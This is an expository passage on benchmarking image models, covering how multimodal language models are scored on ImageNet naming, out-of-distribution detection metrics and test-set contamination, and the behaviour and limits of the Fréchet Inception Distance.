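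A model can score low on naming objects even when its internal features hold most of the information needed to identify them. In the 2024 study, a simple classifier trained on LLaVA-1.5's internal features reached 77.1 per cent on ImageNet, not far below the 85.2 per cent from CLIP's own features. The study attributed the low naming scores mainly to training data, because the models did worse on classes that seldom appeared there.

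### Follow-up questions

Ging and colleagues used WordNet's tree to give models a second chance to be specific. The procedure has four steps:

1. Crop the photograph to its largest labelled box and ask a general question, such as "What's this?"
2. If the reply does not match the label, compare it with every concept above the label in the tree.
3. If one of them is close enough to the reply, use it in a second question. After "a black dog standing in the water", the question is "What type of dog is this?"
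4. If none is close enough, ask "What type of object is this?", so that the question does not reveal part of the answer.

Accuracy scored by meaning rose by 8 to 15 percentage points across eight models. BLIP-2, the best of them, improved from 57.1 to 67.2 per cent. CLIP, choosing from the full list of names, scored 77.9 per cent on the same crops.

The second question distinguishes models that can't identify the breed from those that just didn't mention it. But models get this question only after a wrong first answer, so the final score includes a second attempt that CLIP didn't have. The question also confirms that "dog" was correct. Benchmark builders could make the comparison fairer by asking the second question about every image and reporting the two scores separately.

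### Partial credit

Another way to handle "dog" for a Norwich terrier is to give it part of a point. One common measure counts the concepts that the answer and the label share on their way down the tree:

credit = 2 × shared concepts / (concepts in the answer's branch + concepts in the label's branch)

Counting from "mammal", the label's branch has eight concepts:

mammal → placental → carnivore → canine → dog → hunting dog → terrier → Norwich terrier

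| Answer | Concepts in its branch | Shared | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwich terrier | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| terrier | 7 | 7 | 0.93 |
| Norfolk terrier | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| dog | 5 | 5 | 0.77 |
| tabby | 7 | 3 | 0.40 |

The false answer "Norfolk terrier" gets more credit than the true answer "dog". Credit also depends on where the count starts. If it starts at "dog" instead of "mammal", the credit for "dog" falls from 0.77 to 0.40. WordNet also has more levels for some kinds of thing than for others, so equally vague answers earn different credit in different classes. The shares of specific, general and wrong answers are easier to interpret than an average of these credits.

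### Whether answers agree from level to level

A model that names a Norwich terrier correctly should also choose "dog" over "cat" and "terrier" over "hound". *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) tests this with about a million four-option questions from four datasets. Each question's options all come from the same level of a taxonomy, including some that are easy to confuse. The paper attributes models' difficulty with these questions mainly to the language model.

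A model can be accurate at each level and still give inconsistent answers across levels. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time at each of four levels. It gets the whole branch right for 90 per cent of images if its mistakes at every level fall on the same images, but for only 60 per cent if no image has more than one mistake. A builder should therefore report both the accuracy at each level and the share of images with every level right.

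Testers can also make the model work down the tree, choosing one branch at a time. *MYOPIA* (2026) compares this with direct naming for GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and a smaller Llama model. The model can't go back after a wrong choice, so errors add up. If it were right 95 per cent of the time at each step and its mistakes were independent, it would reach the right class after seven steps only 70 per cent of the time. The study also includes a test in which the model reasons step by step without a fixed tree, which helps separate the effect of the tree from that of reasoning. That test uses 100 images for each model and dataset, so its margin of error could be as much as ten points either way.

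For such a test on ImageNet, the dog branch is safer than branches with gaps like the one between "tusker" and the elephants.

### One photograph under every format

Suppose a model recognises the dog in a photograph as a terrier but can't tell a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier, and guesses "Norfolk" when it has to choose. The original label, "Norwich terrier", is correct.

| Format | Answer | Verdict |
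|---|---|---|
| Open, has to contain the class name | "a small brown terrier" | wrong |
| Open, nearest class name | "a small brown terrier" | depends on the text encoder |
| Open, judge accepts general answers | "a small brown terrier" | right |
| Open, partial credit | "a small brown terrier" | 0.93 |
| Follow-up: "What type of terrier is this?" | "Norfolk terrier" | wrong |
| Four options: teapot, volcano and container ship are the wrong ones | "Norwich terrier" | right |
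| Four options: three other terriers are the wrong ones, including the Norfolk | "Norfolk terrier" | wrong |
| Full list | "Norfolk terrier" | wrong |
| Full list with repair | "Norfolk terrier" | wrong, since the answer is on the list and the repair leaves it alone |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. If the claim is that the model can tell breeds apart, the full list or the confusable options give the right result. If the claim is only that it recognises a dog, both are too strict, and the builder should pool the breeds into one class before scoring.

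### What to state with the score

Giving models the full list of classes, with repair, is the best default for comparing multimodal language models with other kinds of models, because every model then chooses among the same 1,000 classes. Asking for open answers is closer to how people use multimodal language models. Offering four options is reasonable when a model can't take a long prompt, provided the wrong options are hard to tell from the right one.

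Scores also depend on how images are grouped and how the answer is requested. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL with ten images per request. When all ten came from one class, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 86.0 per cent and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5 to 77.0, because the models tended to repeat a label within a request. Many copies of ImageNet keep each class in its own folder, so a script that reads the files in order would inflate scores this way. Asking for a class number instead of a name lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 64.2 to 48.0 per cent.

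A published result should therefore include:

- the exact prompt, the class names, and the model's version and date
- the number of options, how the tester chose the wrong ones, and the accuracy of random guessing
- the rule for turning a reply into a class, with the name of any text encoder or judging model
- the share of answers outside the list, and the score with and without the repair
- the number of images per request and their order
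- the labels used, and how the scoring treats images with several valid labels or none
- the margin of error from the choice of images as well as from repeated runs. GPT-4o's 74.7 per cent varied by only a few tenths of a point when the testers repeated the run, but with 625 images the sampling margin is about 3.4 points either way.

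## Testing on content outside the 1,000 classes

ImageNet-1k has no class for giraffes, so a supervised classifier limited to its classes will mislabel any photograph of one. Some benchmarks test whether a model can detect such images and withhold a label. The missing classes also affect the usual score for image generators, which compares images using a network trained on the 1,000 classes.

### How to score the detection of unknown objects

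Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. The tester mixes ImageNet's validation images with pictures of things that have no class, and the model has to accept the known images and reject the unknown ones. A detector gives each picture a score and accepts it if the score reaches a threshold. The standard baseline takes the classifier's highest class probability as the score:

S(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x)

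Here pₖ(x) is the probability of class k for image x. The idea is that a classifier should be less sure of its answer when no class fits. Suppose a detector gives nine pictures these scores:

| Pictures | Scores |
|---|---|
| five known | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 |
| four unknown | 0.85, 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the share of known-unknown picture pairs in which the known picture scores higher. This holds for 16 of the 20 pairs here, so the detector's AUROC is 0.80. Random scores would give 0.5.

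The false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall is the share of unknown pictures that the detector accepts when its threshold is just low enough to accept at least 95 per cent of the known ones. With only five known pictures, it must accept all five, so the threshold is 0.40. At that threshold it also accepts two of the four unknown pictures, a rate of 50 per cent. If the lowest-scoring known picture had scored 0.65 instead, the rate would be 25 per cent, while AUROC would rise only to 0.85.

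The two measures can give different impressions because the false-positive rate depends so much on the lowest-scoring known pictures. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports one test in which an AUROC of 0.83 went with a false-positive rate of 65 per cent. Neither measure reflects whether the model names the known objects correctly, so a builder should also report accuracy.

### Known objects in "unknown" test sets

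Both measures assume that the unknown pictures really are unknown. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, count a picture as unknown only if it shows nothing from the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They looked at 400 random pictures from each of the common test sets, ignored the unclear ones, and found many known objects:

| Test set | Where the pictures came from | Share with a known object |
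|---|---|---|
| Places | photographs of scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | wildlife photographs | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | the full ImageNet database | 41.6% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | classes on ImageNet's 2010 list but not its 2012 list | 26.9% |
| Textures | photographs of patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | the full ImageNet database | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images | 4.9% |

Some categories overlap with ImageNet-1k by definition, such as "hayfield" in Places, since "hay" is an ImageNet-1k class. In other cases, an object from one of the 1,000 classes appears by chance, such as a zebra among the pictures of stripes.

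The full ImageNet database still contains pictures of the same things after the 1,000 classes are removed, because WordNet's tree misses many overlaps between classes. For example, most pictures in the "police dog" class show German shepherds, which are one of the 1,000 classes, but the tree doesn't place "police dog" above or below any other dog class.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-O in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They removed the 1,000 classes from the full database, kept the pictures that a ResNet-50 confidently labelled as one of those classes, and chose 2,000 clear ones by hand. This kind of failure screen has the weakness that Guo measured in others, since a classifier may be confident because the labelled object is there. But of the five sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues traced to the full database, ImageNet-O has the lowest share of pictures containing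 objects from the 1,000 classes, so the selection by hand probably removed many of them.

For the 20 per cent figure, Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for objects from all 1,000 classes, but ImageNet-O was made for classifiers that choose among only 200 of them. Some of the objects they found are therefore still outside the classes such a classifier can choose from.

Known objects put a floor under the false-positive rate. If a share q of the "unknown" pictures contain them, a detector that accepts 95 per cent of known objects and rejects everything else will have a measured rate of:

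0.95 × q

That is 19 per cent on ImageNet-O and 57 per cent on Places, for a detector that never accepts a truly unknown picture.

A weaker model can get a better result. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background, accepted the picture as containing an ImageNet class, and was marked wrong. A less accurate ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so it rejected the picture and was marked correct.

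Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the pictures that contained objects from the 1,000 classes and scored two detectors again. On Species, the false-positive rate fell by 25.6 points for the baseline and by 33.2 points for a detector that measures how far a picture's features are from those of the 1,000 classes. The removed pictures had made the second detector's advantage look smaller than it was.

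### NINCO, a test set checked picture by picture

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. They chose classes that don't fit any name given to an ImageNet class. This ruled out the Sumatran orangutan, because ImageNet's class is called "orangutan" even though the Latin name beside it refers only to the Bornean species. They inspected every picture themselves, using a classifier's top five guesses as a reminder of what to look for, and removed any doubtful ones.

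The best detector in their comparison still accepted most pictures in some classes:

| NINCO class | ImageNet class it resembles | Pictures accepted as known |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | sea lion | 98% |
| cat-faced spider | barn spider | 91% |
| doughnut | bagel | 84% |
| chicken quesadilla | burrito | 73% |
| spaghetti bolognese | carbonara | 69% |

These mistakes do not mean that a network cannot distinguish the animals or dishes. A classifier trained on the full database, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92 per cent of the fur seal pictures correctly. Training only on ImageNet-1k does not require a classifier to learn distinctions that are absent from its labels.

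Results differ so much between classes that a builder should publish all 64 rates as well as the average. More than half of NINCO's classes come from the Species wildlife photographs, so the average is weak evidence about unknown household objects.

NINCO comes with 17 sets of artificial images, such as plain black ones, that any detector should reject. Some detectors that did well on photographs accepted every black image. This could matter in practice because a faulty or covered camera produces black images.

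Newer work often uses checked sets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO alongside ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 hand-picked pictures from 637 classes. But *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*, a survey from the same year, still lists the older Places and Textures sets as typical sources of unknown pictures. AUROC and the false-positive rate are still the metrics in use, so the main improvement has been in the pictures.

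### What "unknown" means for models trained on the web

A model trained on web images has almost certainly seen giraffes, doughnuts and fur seals. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that ImageNet-O becomes trivial for models trained on the full ImageNet database. For web-trained models, "unknown" can only mean that a class is not on the list the tester supplied.

It is still reasonable to test whether a model can reject pictures of things outside the 1,000 classes. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) describes a common method for image-text models, in which the tester gives the model the class names plus other names from outside the list. The model rejects a picture if the outside names fit it better, so the result depends on which outside names the tester chooses. When Bitterwolf and colleagues gave CLIP only the 1,000 class names, it did worse on NINCO than classifiers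 trained on ImageNet.

To test a multimodal language model, a benchmark builder could give it the class list with a "none of these" option and mix NINCO's pictures with pictures of the 1,000 classes. The builder should report both the share of NINCO's pictures for which the model correctly answers "none of these" and the share of the other pictures for which it gives that answer by mistake. With only the first number, a model that always answers "none of these" would look perfect.

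*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses familiar objects that are incidental to a scene or have an unusual form. It does not rely on unknown categories, because nobody can list everything in these models' training data. The photographs come from COCO and three other datasets, two of them made for self-driving cars. Two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each labelled object matched its picture. An object qualified if its score was very low or if another category scored higher.

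The resulting test has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. GPT-4o was right on 92.0 per cent of ordinary items, 73.4 per cent of those that one of the two models had flagged, and 65.1 per cent of those that both had flagged. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

OODBench is useful for finding objects that models overlook, but it does not test whether models can reject something unknown. Because it selects examples that models fail on, it may also have collected wrong labels from the source datasets, and people checked only samples of the result.

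Luo and colleagues also test unfamiliar concepts, but they determine separately for each model which concepts are unfamiliar. Their benchmark, OODConceptBench, has 560 concepts, including recent, fictional and culturally specific ones. For each model, they measured how strongly 2,000 unrelated images matched the concept names and set a threshold above the scores of about 95 per cent of those images. A model counts as recognising a concept in a picture if their match score exceeds that threshold.

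None of 37 image-text models recognised more than 60 per cent of the pictures in the harder part. The concepts in that part were about as close in meaning to the nearest ImageNet class as those in the full set, so distance from ImageNet's classes does not explain the difficulty.

The 60 per cent ceiling may be due as much to the pictures as to the models. Luo and colleagues left ordinary web-search errors in their collection, then built the harder part from pictures that CLIP matched poorly to their concepts, which again selects pictures because a model failed on them. Until people have checked the labels, the benchmark is better for comparing models than for estimating how much they fail to recognise.

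### How the Fréchet Inception Distance works

The most common score for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. Inception-v3, a supervised classifier trained on ImageNet, gives each picture an embedding of 2,048 features, which it would normally use to calculate its class scores. The tester then works out the average of each feature and how the features vary together, separately for the two sets:

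FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½), where the subscript r marks the real pictures and 9 the generated ones

The μ's are the lists of averages, and the Σ's are the covariance matrices, which record the variation. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first part of the formula measures how far apart the averages are, and the rest measures how much the variation differs. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real pictures had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones had 6 and 1, the FID would be 1 + 1 = 2.

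A lower FID is better, but a score of zero does not prove that two sets are the same, because different sets can share their averages and covariances. The score also depends on the number of images. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) compared random samples of ImageNet's training images with the whole training set. The FID was 4.13 for 10,000 images and 0.85 for 50,000, although every image was real. Scores are comparable only if they use the same number of images, usually 50,000, and the same reference set.

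### Better scores without better pictures

One simple calculation turns the 2,048 features into ImageNet class scores. ImageNet has no class for faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) mapped which parts of face pictures affected FID most. These parts were usually outside the face, around objects that do have classes, such as seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards.

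They then tried to improve the score without changing the generator. First, they selected generated pictures so that Inception's top answers were distributed as they were for real pictures, with the same share of "seat belt", for instance. This lowered FID by about 10 per cent. They next produced 250,000 candidates from the same generator, calculated how often to draw each one to minimise FID, and drew 50,000. To see whether the pictures had really improved, they repeated the comparison with features from CLIP:

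| Pictures | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

The selected pictures did not look clearly better, even though FID improved by 60 per cent, which would normally count as a breakthrough. FID improved almost as much for cats, which have several ImageNet classes, as for faces, so the problem is not limited to subjects that ImageNet lacks.

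Training can unintentionally have an effect similar to selecting pictures this way. Projected FastGAN, a generator trained with the help of an ImageNet classifier, had about the same FID on faces as an older generator, StyleGAN2, although its faces were visibly more distorted. The distance based on CLIP's features correctly ranked StyleGAN2 higher. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following one training run or comparing small changes to the same generator.

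FID can also get worse as individual pictures improve. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) studied a generator that took more steps to make each picture. The extra steps raised its pictures' scores on a measure of human preference, but also raised its FID against COCO. Two-thirds of the rise in FID came from a drift towards simple pictures of a single subject. They found the same main difference from COCO with features from DINOv2, which learned without labels, so ImageNet's classes did not cause it. COCO's photographs are cluttered, and FID measures how closely pictures resemble the reference set, whether or not that resemblance makes them better.

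### What researchers report alongside FID

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, trained generators to minimise FID directly and reached an FID of 0.72. ImageNet's real validation images score 1.68 against the training set, yet people still preferred them to images from the best generator in the study. So an FID below that of real photographs is not evidence that a generator has matched them.

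They propose a broader score that repeats the comparison with six networks. For each network, they divide the generated pictures' distance from the training set by the validation images' distance, and then average the six ratios. Real validation images score 1 by definition. The table shows one generator after further training against different networks:

| Network used in the further training | FID | Average ratio |
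|---|---|---|
| none | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| Inception-v3, SigLIP 2 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |

The version trained against SigLIP 2 had the worst FID but showed better object structure than the version with the best FID. The average ratio also depends on the training, because it includes all three networks in the table. Yang and colleagues present it as an improvement on FID rather than a substitute for human judgement.

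A simpler addition is to use the same formula with DINOv2's features. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), Stein and colleagues recommended this in 2023 because Inception's features agreed poorly with people's judgements of modern generators. Two other measures, KID and CMMD, compare how similar pictures are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets, without reducing each set to averages and covariances. CMMD uses CLIP's features, but KID still uses Inception's, and the selection trick that lowered FID worked just as well on KID.

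A generator should not be scored with a network it also uses. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports both the DINOv2 distance and CMMD, and treats CMMD as the more independent check because its generator uses DINOv2 features.

All these scores combine realism and variety in one number, whereas precision and recall measure them separately. Precision is the share of generated pictures whose features fall close to those of some real picture, and recall is the share of real pictures whose features fall close to those of some generated one. "Close" means within the distance from that other picture to one of its nearest neighbours in its own set, which can be very large. When Vashist and colleagues added visible distortion to 5,000 photographs, precision stayed at 1.00. The test was lenient because the reference set contained the original of each distorted picture,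 but a measure of realism should still have fallen.

Vashist and colleagues suggest reporting the distances themselves. The average distance from each generated picture to the nearest real one measures realism, and the average distance from each real picture to the nearest generated one measures variety. The realism distance rose steadily with the distortion, from 31.4 to 35.0. Both distances still depend on the network used and the number of pictures, so a builder has to report those too.
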